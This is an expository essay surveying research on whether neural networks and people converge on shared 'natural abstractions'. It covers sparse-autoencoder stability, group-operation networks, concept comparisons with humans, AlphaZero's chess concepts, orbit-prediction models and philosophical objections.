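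Individual unstable features rarely recurred, but the region of activity they covered did. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this using artificial data with known features. Eighty features pointed in general directions, and the other twenty lay in a single plane. Autoencoders recovered the eighty almost perfectly, but a feature from the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, since other sets of directions in the plane could serve nearly as well. Similarly, a gear's state can be described by its speed and temperature or by two mixtures of them. An autoencoder finds the plane but doesn't consistently find the same pair of axes. The researchers do not claim that this explains every unstable feature in a real model.

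They also ran the procedure on a version of GPT-2 with random weights. The stable features almost disappeared, so the stability in the trained network reflects something it learned. Automatically generated descriptions of the random network's features could still score well, which makes a high-scoring description weak evidence that a feature is real.

Feature stability also depends on the type of autoencoder and the amount of training data. An older type, which uses a simple penalty to keep most features inactive, had only 0.3% unstable features, but explained 83% of the variation instead of 89%. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared autoencoders trained on small samples with a reference trained on 500 million tokens (words or parts of words). For Gemma-2-2B, the share of strictly matched features rose from 2% with 5 million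 tokens to 29% with 50 million, although 5 million were already enough for a fairly good reconstruction. They also proved that the features will eventually match if there is a unique best dictionary and training finds it. The planes in the artificial data suggest that there is often no unique best dictionary.

Some agreement remains even when the training data is entirely different. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) found that autoencoders trained on different collections of text embeddings shared 25% to 57% of their directions under a strict matching rule. Principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions of greatest variation, reached at most 15%.

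Tools for finding circuits are unstable in a similar way. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) ran one such tool repeatedly on the same networks under five input conditions. Between 87% and 89% of the connections reported for only one condition appeared in just one run out of three, while 60% to 82% of those common to all five conditions appeared in every run. The connections in this common core were enough to reproduce most of the full circuit's performance. So if two laboratories published different circuits for one behaviour, much of the difference could be noise around the same core.

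### Networks that settle on different solutions

Small networks that learn group operations are a clearer case of real differences, because mathematicians already know the possible features. A group is a set of operations that can be combined and undone, such as moving the hand of a 12-hour clock forward by some number of hours. Another example is S₅, the 120 ways of rearranging five objects. Chughtai and colleagues trained networks to take two members of a group, a and b, and output their combination, ab.

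By their account, the network turns each member into a matrix ρ, chosen so that multiplying matrices mirrors combining members:

ρ(a) · ρ(b) = ρ(ab).

It then gives every possible answer c the score tr[ρ(ab) · ρ(c⁻¹)], where c⁻¹ is the member that undoes c and tr adds up the numbers on the matrix's diagonal. The right answer gets the highest score.

On the clock, the matrices are rotations, and the score is

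2 cos[30° · k · (a + b − c)]

for some whole number k. Take 8 + 7, which is 3 on a clock. With k = 1, the answer 3 scores 2, and its neighbours 2 and 4 score 1.73. With k = 5, the answer 3 again scores 2, but the closest rivals are now 8 and 10. A network that adds both scores gives 3 a total of 4 and nothing else more than 2. Different networks can therefore solve the same problem with different values of k, or with different combinations of them.

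Chughtai and colleagues examined two architectures on seven groups, with four seeds each, and concluded that every network used a method of this kind. But the networks used different members of the family. Across 50 further seeds for S₅, the networks usually learned two of the six useful representations (the group theory term for such sets of matrices), most often the same two. Some networks learned different ones or more than two, and one representation never appeared. This supports weak universality and contradicts the strong form.

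*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) repeated the experiment on S₅ and S₆ and concluded that the networks were using a different algorithm from the one originally proposed. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) found structure that both earlier studies had missed and partly reconciled them. Wu and colleagues tested their explanation by using it to prove a minimum accuracy for each network without trying every input. It guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the S₅ networks, while the earlier explanations alone gave no useful guarantee. The explanation is therefore still incomplete for many networks. But the dispute was about how the networks use the representations, so it does not affect the evidence that networks differ in which representations they contain. Wu and colleagues also found that each neuron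 works with a single representation.

A theorem now explains much of the variation. In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) proved that training a simplified two-layer network almost surely drives each neuron to one representation. In groups where the order of composition doesn't matter, such as clock arithmetic, each neuron learns whichever representation is strongest in its random starting weights, and every representation is equally likely. The networks therefore differ because their starting weights differ. It also follows that a wide enough network of this type would almost certainly contain every representation, so two very wide networks would have the same features.

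Another reported difference between networks disappeared on closer study. Researchers had reported that networks learn modular addition, the clock problem with other numbers of hours, by one of two circuits. The "Clock" circuit adds angles, while the "Pizza" circuit treats two points on a circle as arrows and adds those. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) analysed groups of neurons with the same k instead of single neurons. In networks of both kinds, including two from the original study, the groups traced out the same disc, and two dimensions captured over 99% of the variation. A design that receives the two numbers side by side produced a different shape, a torus (the surface of a ring), but flattening the torus in the right way gives the disc.

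Separately trained language models also differ in ways that are hard to attribute to an analysis tool. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained 26 small transformer designs from scratch, up to 50 times each. They compared attention heads, the components that control how much each word draws on earlier ones. For each head, they found the most similar attention pattern in the same layer of the other copies. In one eight-layer design, the average similarity was about 1.0 in the first layer but 0.70 in the fifth. Changing the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights, made heads in the deeper designs much more alike across copies and hardly affected performance.

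Attention patterns refer to the same words in every network, so this comparison needs no dictionary. It could miss a function that one head performs in one network and several heads share in another. Bali and colleagues also found that the residual stream, the running total of all the layers' outputs, was more alike across copies than the heads were. They measured this similarity with CKA, which is on a different scale from the head comparison and can be high even for untrained transformers, so the contrast is only suggestive. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) gives a simpler example from networks that learn to match brackets. With one extra seed, attention in the first layer specialised in the task instead of attention in the second, and accuracy was comparable.

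*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) proposes how networks could share features even though their parts differ. In its experiments with a two-layer transformer and Pythia-70m, copies trained from different seeds had the same features after the researchers rotated one network's activity to fit the other's. A rotation can match many features only if the angles between them are the same in both networks. In a plane, for example, a rotation can take directions at 0°, 40° and 100° to 30°, 70° and 130°, but not to 30°, 50° and 160°. If the finding holds for large models, tools that read activity should transfer between networks better than tools that depend on particular weights.

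### The same picture from disordered parts

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that behave almost identically but have different internals. The first came from Picbreeder, a website where people "bred" pictures over many generations by choosing the ones they liked. It takes the position of a point and returns its colour, so its entire behaviour is one picture, a roughly symmetrical skull. The second had the same design but started from random weights. Kumar and colleagues trained it in the ordinary way to draw the same skull, which it did almost perfectly.

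In such a network, every neuron's behaviour is also a picture. In the bred network, symmetry appears in the early layers, and separate neurons correspond to the eyes, nose and mouth. Changing one weight opens or closes the mouth. In the trained network, the skull does not become symmetrical until the final layer, and changing any weight distorts the picture meaninglessly. Kumar and colleagues call this a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because separate parts do a job that one could do, and entangled because things that should be independent affect one another.

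Kumar and colleagues tested whether a rotation was hiding tidy features in the trained network, as it does in other comparisons. They looked for better axes with principal component analysis and also changed the weights in random directions, a test that does not depend on the choice of axes. The disorder remained, so the networks themselves seem to differ.

It is less clear how far this result applies to networks that do useful work. The argument for natural abstractions relies on limited memory and varied tasks, but the trained skull network only had to reproduce one picture, with every point available as training data. It also had more capacity than it needed, since the bred network needed only 24 distinct neuron patterns. The two networks came from very different processes, so the experiment shows that ordinary training can miss a good abstraction, but it doesn't show that two ordinary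 training runs would produce different representations.

Kumar and colleagues argue that large models could have the same problem. Their language-model example is an old one from GPT-3, released in 2020, which correctly added three small numbers of pencils, pens and erasers in all three trials but got the same sum wrong every time for chickens, ducks and geese. They accept that such failures have become harder to find, but point out that good answers do not rule out fractured internals. They expect the problem to be worst where training examples are scarce, because training then does little to make the network reuse what it has learned elsewhere. If so, shared features would be most common for everyday concepts and least common at the edges of human knowledge, which is consistent with the finding that networks are less similar on rare words than on common ones.

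## Do networks learn the concepts that people use?

Different networks could learn the same concepts as one another and still not learn the ones people use. In comparisons with people, language models group everyday objects much as people do, but match people less well on abstract and social concepts. Most of these models learned from human text and pictures, so the concepts they share with us may come from that data. The few networks that learned without human examples are therefore especially useful for testing whether networks learn human concepts independently.

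### How far people agree with one another

A child who hears "dog" used for a few different dogs will usually apply the word correctly to new ones. The examples alone don't settle the meaning, because they also fit "furry thing", "animal on a lead" and many stranger categories. Children could hardly learn so fast unless they started with a short list of likely categories, and adults must have much the same list, or children would keep settling on the wrong meanings. The list may be short because the world has few good categories, as the natural abstraction hypothesis holds, or because people have similar brains and upbringings.

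Languages set the boundaries between concepts in different places. Russian has separate everyday words for light and dark blue, and a single word for both the hand and the arm. People also associate different things with the same word. In *Human-AI Perceptual Alignment by Playing Hues and Cues*, Alabau-Bosque, Vila-Tomás and colleagues (2026) asked 316 people to choose, from a board of 480 colours, the one that best fitted a word. About 11% of answers for foods fell outside the range predicted from everyone else's answers, compared with 20% for words from popular culture. Most of the participants spoke Spanish, and they overwhelmingly chose yellow for "tractor", although real tractors are usually red or green. The researchers attribute this to a popular song about a yellow tractor.

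People who picture tractors in different colours can still agree about which machines are tractors. Different associations are therefore weak evidence of different concepts, in networks as well as in people.

### Everyday objects

Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, compared 77 open language models with people on 128 objects, such as a lion, a banjo and a car. They repeatedly asked each model which of two objects was more similar to a third. From 35,000 answers per model, they built a map in 30 dimensions that placed objects close together if the model judged them similar. The human map came from 4.7 million judgments by more than 12,000 people, who had picked the odd one out of three objects. The researchers rotated, shifted and rescaled each model's map to fit the human one as closely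 as possible, then calculated

R² = 1 − (squared distances that remain) / (total squared variation in the human map).

A perfect match scores 1.

Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow written requests, was the strongest predictor of a close match. Models that had wider layers or could take in longer texts also did better. The number of parameters correlated with the score at 0.45, but added little predictive power once the researchers accounted for the other factors. Training on images as well as text didn't help, although the sample included few such models. The match was closer for furniture and containers than for animals and food, and closer for typical, concrete objects than for words with several meanings.

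Instruction-tuned models may match people better partly because they are better at answering the question they are asked. Models' scores on a test of instruction-following had a correlation of 0.68 with how closely they matched people. FastText, a far smaller and older system that gives each word one fixed list of numbers based on how people use it, also matched the human map notably well. This suggests that a system can learn much of the human map, such as that lions are more like tigers than like banjos, from word statistics alone.

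### Abstract and social concepts

Agreement is harder to find for words such as "justice", which don't refer to anything people can see or touch. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) repeated two psychology experiments with 21 language models. In the first, participants see an abstract noun and list four properties, situations or associations that come to mind. The researchers sorted the answers into four kinds: sensory and bodily experience, emotions and inner states, social situations, and verbal associations. For each kind, they correlated its share of a model's answers with its share of people's answers across 293 words, then averaged the four correlations.

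The best model scored 0.38, while two separate groups of people would score an estimated 0.97. In the second experiment, which used 235 abstract words and different categories, the figures were 0.37 and 0.92. Larger models were not reliably closer to people. The models gave too many verbal associations and too few emotions, and they resembled one another much more than they resembled people. Chlapanis and colleagues suggest that overlapping training data and methods may partly explain this.

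The models came much closer to people in a third experiment, which asked them directly to rate 751 nouns on 14 dimensions, such as how strongly each word relates to emotion. The best model's agreement with human ratings was 0.76, compared with an estimated 0.87 between groups of people, and larger models did better. On the 93 words used in both this experiment and the first listing experiment, models reached 78% of the human level when rating but only 32% when listing. Sparse autoencoders for two Gemma 3 models also had features that tracked most of the dimensions, with correlations of about 0.6 to 0.8. When the researchers steered one of the models with a "social" feature, it listed more social properties.

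The models therefore seem to have much of the relevant information but to use it differently from people. The ratings are better evidence of which concepts a model has, and the lists are better evidence of how it connects them. Those connections also matter to anyone who hopes to state an AI system's goal in words like "justice", because two minds can share a concept and still draw different conclusions from it.

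Instruction tuning had the opposite effect in the listing experiments, where models without it were moderately closer to people. The tasks may explain the difference, since following instructions helps a model choose between two named objects, while an open-ended list leaves more room for any habits of phrasing picked up later in training.

Alabau-Bosque and colleagues tested 162 models that had learned to match pictures with captions on their colour task. A model's answer was the colour whose representation was most similar to its representation of the word. The models did best on concrete things such as foods, animals and plants. In one family of models, 3% of first choices for plants fell outside the human range, compared with 13% of people's answers. Every family did worse on subjective words and popular culture. For example, people chose red for "rage" and purple for "feminism", while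 the models' most frequent choices were blue and pink.

In many of the failures, the models chose one particular blue square, which some models also chose for nonsense words and strings of random characters. This suggests that those models had no colour association for the word, rather than an alien one. One exception is "apple", for which the models also chose that square most often. The agreement was also limited to the first choice. When the researchers compared the average of a model's top five colours with the human average, they often found a significant difference for 40% to 70% of the words, even in the concrete categories.

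### Brain activity

Researchers also compare a network's activity with a person's brain activity. They give both the same story, fit a linear formula that predicts the brain scan from the network's activity, and test the formula on new passages. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviews 25 brain-scanning studies, most of which used this method, and concludes that larger and more capable language models generally predict brain activity better. This would fit the idea that brains and models are converging on one representation of the world.

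Some of the studies in the review weaken that conclusion. As in comparisons between networks, a model's size alone can raise its score. When one team controlled for this by comparing trained models with untrained ones of the same size, the advantage of larger models shrank or reversed. Another team found that models trained on 100 million words, a realistic amount for a child, matched brain activity almost as well as models trained on billions. One study found that instruction tuning improved the match by 6% on average, but another found no significant benefit among models of equal size. However, the match with brain activity persisted in a further study that accounted for individual words and for how well the model predicted the next word. Models and brains therefore seem to share something beyond vocabulary, though it may have little to do with scale.

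Comparing brains and language models using stories can pick up superficial similarities, such as a shared response to rare words. Pinier, Acuña Vargas and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Show Signs of Alignment with Human Neurocognition*, used abstract patterns instead. They recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 25 people completing sequences of icons with structures such as ABCDDCBA, and gave eight language models the same sequences in words. Patterns that a model represented similarly also tended to produce similar activity at the front of the human head. The average correlation was 0.61, compared with 0.02 for activity recorded while the participants rested before each trial.

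Pinier and colleagues don't claim that people and models reason in the same way. They used only eight patterns, so some of the match might be due to a simple property, such as how often neighbouring symbols repeat.

### Copied concepts

Nearly all the models in these comparisons learned from text that people wrote or pictures that people took and captioned. A network that predicts human writing has to represent the concepts that writers use, whether or not they are natural abstractions. For example, a language model will represent star signs because people write about them so much, but that doesn't show that star signs are a good summary of anyone's personality. Photographs have a weaker form of the same problem, since people tend to photograph things they have names for.

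The main weakness in the evidence that networks share human concepts is that the networks may have copied those concepts from human data. Copying and natural abstraction usually predict the same thing, because if human concepts are natural, human writing will be full of natural concepts. We can separate the two explanations only by studying systems that had little or no human data to copy.

### Human chess concepts in a self-taught network

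AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, is one such system. It learned chess entirely by playing against itself. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) tested whether it had acquired human chess concepts. The researchers wrote these concepts as formulas, many taken from Stockfish, a conventional chess engine. Some were simple, such as whether a player is in check or still has both bishops, while others scored the mobility of the pieces or the overall position. The researchers trained linear probes to predict each formula's value from the network's activity, using up to 100,000 positions, and tested the probes on new positions.

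The probes recovered many of the concepts at least in part. For many concepts, the probes did poorly on the raw board and on the untrained network, so training had made the information easier to read. Their accuracy often began to improve around 32,000 steps into a training run of a million. Within the network, most of the improvement came in the first half of the layers.

This is some of the best evidence that people and networks share concepts, because AlphaZero had no human games to copy. The evidence has the usual limits of a probing study. Chess is also a narrow domain whose rules make concepts such as "check" important to any competent player, so convergence on them is less surprising than it would be for "friendship" or "tree".

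The match also weakened in places as AlphaZero improved. Stockfish's score for threats became easier to read from the network and then harder, and its count of material (the total value of the pieces) became harder to read from the later layers. Perhaps stronger players stop relying on these human concepts. Or AlphaZero may have measured threats better than Stockfish's formula does, in which case the weaker match on threats would reflect the formula's crudeness.

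### Chess concepts that people lacked

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for concepts in AlphaZero that human players did not have. Before moving, AlphaZero compares many possible continuations. The researchers took the network's activity along the line that it preferred, z⁺, and along a worse one, z⁻. They then searched for a direction v, with as few non-zero entries as possible, such that

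v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step. Such a direction might represent whatever made the preferred plan attractive.

The researchers kept a direction only if it passed two tests. Examples of the concept it represented had to help another network learn to play similar positions, and patterns of activity from AlphaZero's own games had to reconstruct the direction better than patterns from human games. In one example, most strong players would continue an attack near the enemy king by capturing with a rook, but AlphaZero withdraws its queen and slowly regroups on the other side of the board.

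Four top grandmasters tried to solve puzzles based on these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Their scores rose from 0% to 42%, from 33% to 58%, from 25% to 42% and from 38% to 44%. Each player saw only 12 to 16 puzzles at each stage, so the smallest gain was a single puzzle. The study had no comparison group, so practice or easier puzzles could account for some of the improvement.

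The experiment gives modest support to the claim that any general-purpose mind can learn the whole pool of natural abstractions, since people did seem to pick up ideas that human players had missed for centuries. But the researchers had already discarded any concept that another network couldn't learn from examples, which may have removed the ones people were least likely to understand. The concepts they kept often combined familiar chess ideas in new ways. So AlphaZero may still contain concepts that no grandmaster could learn.

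### Orbits without Newton

Planetary motion is a harder test, because physicists know exactly which concepts to look for. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated sequences of planets moving around stars. It predicted new positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. The researchers then tested whether it had learned Newton's law of gravitation,

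F = G · m₁ · m₂ / r²,

where F is the force between a planet and its star, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant.

The researchers reasoned that a model with the concept of force should learn to predict forces from a few examples, much as a child with the right candidate concepts learns a new word. They therefore fine-tuned the model (trained it further, letting all its weights change) on a small number of true forces. It did badly. After training it on more solar systems, they searched for the formula that best described its predictions and found a different one for each of five samples. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 · m₁)), which doesn't involve distance. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time.

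Vafa and colleagues found something similar in models that predict moves in the board game Othello. After fine-tuning to reconstruct the board, a model often produced one with some pieces wrong but the right set of legal next moves. It had apparently kept little more than its original task required. This fits the argument that minds need varied tasks to form general concepts.

Two replies in February 2026 disputed the result about orbits. In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue that the test destroyed the knowledge it was meant to measure. They repeated the experiment but left the trained network unchanged and fitted only a linear probe. On unfamiliar solar systems, the probe's predictions correlated at 0.91 with the true force, compared with 0.45 for a probe on the raw positions and 0.05 for the fine-tuned network. Every star in the fine-tuning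 data had the same mass, and fine-tuning on this narrow set had weakened the network's information about speed and distance.

So the original network contained information about force, but may not have used it to predict orbits. The best formula for the probe's output included Newton's 1/r², but also a term that isn't in his law.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) blame the design of the original model. It divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, so it had to learn which bins were next to each other, and never did so accurately. They used continuous coordinates instead, added noise during training to make the predictions stable, and varied how many past positions the network received. Their orbits were simpler than those in the original experiment.

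A network given only the planet's last two positions represented the force almost exactly, with an R² of about 0.999. One given 100 positions represented the size and shape of the planet's elliptical path instead, with an R² of about 0.998, and made better long-range predictions. Each network represented the other's quantities less precisely, with an R² of about 0.9. The first network resembles Newton's account of orbits, which calculates each step from the forces at that moment. The second resembles Johannes Kepler's earlier account, which described orbits as ellipses.

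The dispute leaves the natural abstraction hypothesis looking stronger than the original result suggested. Kepler's ellipse is also a human concept, and under Wentworth's account of redundancy it is arguably a more natural summary of a whole orbit than the force is. The ellipse stays the same from year to year, and any stretch of the path contains information about it, whereas the force changes from moment to moment. But changing what the network could see of the past was enough to change which concept it represented best, so the world alone doesn't determine which of the common abstractions a network will use.

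A network that does well on one kind of physics may not do well on others. *Do Physics Foundation Models Learn Generalizable Physics?* (2026) tested five network designs on eight kinds of physical dynamics. Larger models and more complex training data improved some results, but did not reliably stop the models from failing in unfamiliar conditions.

### What would separate copying from convergence?

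The clearest test would be to train a network on data that people haven't shaped, such as recordings from cameras and microphones that nobody aims, without captions or labels, and then look for human concepts inside it. If the hypothesis is right, a network trained on such recordings of wildlife should represent species, but nothing like star signs. A language model would represent both, so finding "species" in one is only weak evidence for the hypothesis. AlphaZero and the orbit models come close to this design, but only in very small domains.

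Researchers could also train two networks on the writings of communities that classify the same plants differently. If each network's internal categories matched its own community's words, that would suggest copying. If both networks represented the same groups of plants despite the different words, that would suggest convergence.

The strongest support would come from a concept that a network found first. The grandmasters learned from AlphaZero's solutions, so their progress shows that people can acquire its concepts, but not that they would have reached them independently. A better experiment would give people and a self-taught network the same unfamiliar environment, keep them apart, and compare the concepts each formed. It would also need several network designs, because the orbit models show how much can depend on a single design choice.

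## Does what counts as natural depend on the observer?

Which concept the orbit networks represented best depended on how much of the past they were given as input. Some critics think this is typical, and that which summaries are natural depends as much on the observer as on the world. Their arguments rule out the strongest version of the hypothesis, that all capable minds use the same concepts regardless of their goals and senses. They don't rule out weaker versions, but some of these are so weak that it is hard to say what would refute them.

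### Goals

*Abstractions are not Natural* (Harwood, 2024) argues that a mind with limited memory keeps the information that helps it reach its goals, and that different goals require different information. Two minds with different goals could therefore form different abstractions even if they lived in the same world and were otherwise identical.

Harwood's thought experiment uses a board of six by six squares, each black or white. A program moves a cursor around the board and can flip the colour of the square under it. Suppose it earns a point for every black square in the top half and every white square in the bottom half. With plenty of memory, it could store a separate instruction for each square, but a short program needs the concepts "top half" and "bottom half". A second program, under the same limit on length, earns points for white squares on the outer rim and black squares in the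 middle, so it needs "rim" and "middle" instead. Each half of the board contains 10 of the 20 rim squares and 8 of the 16 middle ones, so knowing which half a square is in gives no information about whether it is on the rim.

Wentworth replied that minds can converge without similar goals, but only if their goals and surroundings make fairly general-purpose abilities useful. On this view, the environment alone determines which natural abstractions are available. A narrow or weak system will use only some of them, and its goals will affect which ones.

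Harwood's board has almost no natural abstractions for a goal to select from. If every square starts with its own random colour, no square contains information about any other, so there is nothing to abstract under the redundancy account. A reward could single out any of 2³⁶ (about 69 billion) sets of squares, and the program would learn whichever set it was rewarded for. In a world with no structure of its own, concepts depend entirely on goals.

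The players themselves add structure. One reader of the post pointed out that if both programs played on the same board, each would need the other's concepts to predict the other's moves. Even a spectator with no stake in the game would have something to summarise. Suppose one program has finished playing alone, and the spectator doesn't know which. The ten rim squares in the top half are black if the first program played and white if the second did. The eight middle squares in the bottom half are white for the first and black for the second. Any one of these 18 squares reveals who played, which lets the spectator predict the other 17. The player's identity is therefore an exact natural latent for those squares, whatever the spectator wants.

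An observer's goals can affect which quantities in a gas are worth tracking, but they don't create new ones. Suppose someone cares only about the position of one molecule. Knowing the pressure doesn't help them predict it, so pressure looks like an abstraction only for people with ordinary interests. Wentworth answers that collisions soon erase all the other information they could have used. Once the gas has settled, the molecule is equally likely to be anywhere in the box, so the best prediction depends only on where the walls are. This person can ignore the energy and the number of particles, but they have no new quantity to track.

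It is less clear what should count as convergence. Honeybees dance to tell one another where to find nectar, and people have learned to read the dance. A defender of the hypothesis can cite this as proof that a very different mind can acquire a bee's concept. Harwood answers that learning to read the dance took years of study by people who specifically wanted to understand bees, and that it is misleading to say minds converge "naturally" if one has to set out to learn the other's concepts.

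Wentworth's account of general intelligence partly meets this point. In some games, players don't find out how to win until late, so they do best to start by gathering resources and information and building tools useful for almost any goal. A mind in that position has reason to learn many widely useful concepts early and to become good at learning others when it needs them. This supports convergence by default for the most useful concepts, but only convergence on demand for something like the bee dance. The difference matters for interpretability because researchers can't find a concept inside a network that hasn't learned it yet, even if the network could learn it.

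Alex Altair suggested to Harwood that the real question is how quickly concepts change as goals change. Perhaps a small change in goals alters a mind's concepts only slightly, and a large change in concepts requires exponentially different goals. Minds with strange concepts could then exist but would be rare. This idea would also require a way to measure the distance between two goals and between two sets of concepts, and Harwood knew of no work that provided one.

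### Senses

The argument from senses has the same form. Harwood imagines two systems that are identical except that one has a colour camera and the other a black-and-white one. Only the first will form the concept "blue". Harwood suspects that for any concept, somebody could design senses that would prevent a mind from forming it.

Wentworth thinks systems with different senses can converge on the same concepts, but expects that the more their senses differ, the more capable they must be before this happens. People can't see infrared, ultraviolet or radio waves, yet they have useful concepts of them because they learned to build instruments. Another reader mentioned Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind and learned to speak through her other senses. Her case shows that a person can acquire concepts through touch, but her teachers already had those concepts, so it doesn't show that she would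 have formed them alone. Radio waves are better evidence because physicists had to form that concept themselves.

Wentworth accepts that the best summary of a system depends on what an observer can measure. Instruments reduce this dependence over time, but observers that can't build or borrow them, including many trained networks, are limited to the concepts their senses allow.

### The choice of scale

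Wentworth calls the gas argument "territory-first" in *The Plan*, because it is mostly about the gas and hardly mentions any mind. A long-running debate in the philosophy of physics casts doubt on that description. Thermodynamics treats a vast number of microscopic states as one macroscopic state, which is called coarse-graining. If the laws of mechanics don't determine which states to group together, somebody has to choose, and the resulting quantities partly reflect that choice.

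Entropy is the usual example. Ludwig Boltzmann's formula is

S = k ln W,

where W is the number of microscopic states that fit the macroscopic description. Positions and velocities vary continuously, so there are infinitely many such states. To get a finite number, physicists divide the possible values into small cells and count the cells, and nothing in classical mechanics fixes their size.

The size of the cells matters little. Each of the N molecules has three coordinates for position and three for velocity. Halving the width of the cells in all six directions multiplies W by 2⁶ᴺ, which adds 6Nk ln 2 to the entropy. The increase is the same for every macroscopic state of the gas, so the differences in entropy between states, which thermodynamics uses, stay the same. The energy, the volume and the number of particles don't depend on the cells.

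The differences an observer can detect matter more. Suppose a partition divides a box in half, with N molecules of one gas on the left and N of another on the right, at the same temperature. When somebody removes the partition, the gases mix and the entropy rises by 2Nk ln 2. An observer who can't tell the gases apart will record no rise. That observer and one who can tell them apart both correctly predict everything they can measure. Here too, better senses add a concept, the proportion of each gas, without replacing any of the other observer's concepts.

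Wentworth and Lorell avoid cells by treating the states of the gas at two well-separated times as the observables. Energy is redundant because it is conserved, so it can be calculated from either state. It mediates because chaos destroys every other connection between the two states, but this holds only for an observer whose knowledge has finite precision. For an observer with infinitely precise knowledge, the earlier state would determine the later one, and the energy would leave nearly all of that connection unexplained.

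The gas's abstractions therefore depend on the observer being finite. But every physical observer is finite, and collisions magnify errors so quickly that an observer's precision hardly matters. A related objection about time has a similar answer. The laws of mechanics work equally well backwards in time, so physicists need a further assumption to explain why entropy rises only towards the future, usually that the universe began in a state of very low entropy. Everyone in the universe shares that past, so the assumption doesn't make temperature relative to the observer.

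A broader version of the objection is that physics consists of many theories for different scales, which don't always join smoothly. For example, ray optics predicts infinite brightness along the bright lines at the bottom of a swimming pool, where rays bunch together. Wave optics replaces each line with a pattern of fine fringes, which has no counterpart in ray optics. A single set of abstractions could still cover every scale, but people would know only part of it well. A network trained on molecular simulations might rely on concepts from another part, and the agreement between networks trained on photographs and text is little evidence of how easily people could learn those concepts.

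### Too many similar concepts

Charlie Steiner has raised two further worries, which Chan, Lang and Jenner mention in their review. One is that there may be too many natural abstractions that closely resemble each other. People describe one another in different ways in different situations. Suppose a smoker says she wants to quit. A tobacconist predicts her behaviour from what she usually buys, her doctor from what she says, and an old friend from what she tends to be glad about afterwards. All three have a useful concept of "what she wants". If one of these concepts is a natural abstraction, the others probably are too, and there may be a continuous range between them. The structure of the world would then rule out some concepts but leave several to choose from, and anyone who wanted an AI system to use a particular one would have to pick it out with carefully chosen examples.

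*Contra Steiner on Too Many Natural Abstractions* replies that some abstractions are more natural than others. It defines a concept as more natural if more of the learning algorithms that can learn our universe efficiently favour it, and if it is easier to locate in efficient representations of the world. AI systems would mostly use the most natural concept in each cluster. The post's tentative guess is that, for human values, this would be whatever the acceptable versions have in common. A commenter objected that this seems to concede Steiner's point, since the system would learn something other than the concept people wanted.

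The reply works only if learning algorithms clearly favour one concept in each cluster. If they favour the tobacconist's concept and the doctor's almost equally, a small difference in training could decide between them. Wentworth prefers a sharper distinction to a scale of naturalness. In his view, a mind can ignore abstractions and reason correctly with a great deal of computation, or it can use bad ones and make mistakes, but reasoning that is both efficient and correct uses natural abstractions. This excludes many possible concepts, but none of the three about the smoker, which are all efficient and correct in their own settings. The mathematics doesn't help either because, as Chan, Lang and Jenner point out, it defines all of a system's redundant information at once without dividing it into separate concepts, so it can't be used to count them.

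### Concepts that a network never learns

Steiner also worries that a network may not learn the concepts we need, because once it has one way of getting the right answers, training gives it no further reward for learning another. If grass appears in every training picture of a cow and in no others, a network can score perfectly by detecting grass. Which method it finds first may depend on its random starting weights, so two networks could learn different concepts even if the same ones would have been useful to both.

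More varied data would help, since a network that recognizes cows by detecting grass would miss a cow on a beach. Researchers can also encourage a network to explore other solutions during training, but it may then lose an older method when it finds a better one.

How strong this objection is depends on what "natural" means. If a natural abstraction is one that a task can't be done without, a network that lacks it will make errors, and researchers can detect the gap by measuring those errors. If it is only useful, a network might do well without it, and nobody would notice it was missing. Wentworth means something in between, a concept that systems converge on when some process adjusts them in small steps. By that definition, a concept that training often skips isn't natural. This protects the hypothesis from the objection, but only experiments can show how many human concepts meet the definition.

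### Mathematical concepts

Wentworth's theory doesn't cover the counting numbers, which one reader offered Harwood as an obvious example of natural abstractions. This is a notable gap, since it is hard to imagine a capable mind without the concept of three. The theory is about information that many parts of a physical system share, and there is no information without uncertainty. The number of legs on a particular stool qualifies, because photographs from two sides can each reveal it. But the fact that three is prime was never uncertain, so its entropy is zero and no observation of the world reveals anything about it. In the theory, it is a constant, which is trivially redundant and explains no connection between any two things.

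Chan, Lang and Jenner suggest a partial solution to this problem. A mathematical concept that turns up often enough in physical systems may become a natural abstraction of the physical kind. Their example is the Fibonacci sequence (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, ...), in which each number is the sum of the two before it. The number of spirals on a pine cone or sunflower head is usually in this sequence. Somebody who has counted the spirals on pine cones can make a good guess about sunflowers, so the rule summarises something the plants share. This explains why a mind on Earth might learn the sequence, but not why mathematicians on a planet without such plants would also discover it.

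Another possibility is that purely theoretical concepts are the ones that recur within other concepts at many levels. "Tree" appears once, as a summary of the trees on Earth, while "market" is part of our concepts of a single shop, a national economy and perhaps some exchanges between living things. This seems more promising than defining theoretical concepts as those that nothing in the world can change. That definition would fit vectors, which people can't alter the way they can cut down trees, but it would exclude markets, because destroying the Earth would leave none to describe.

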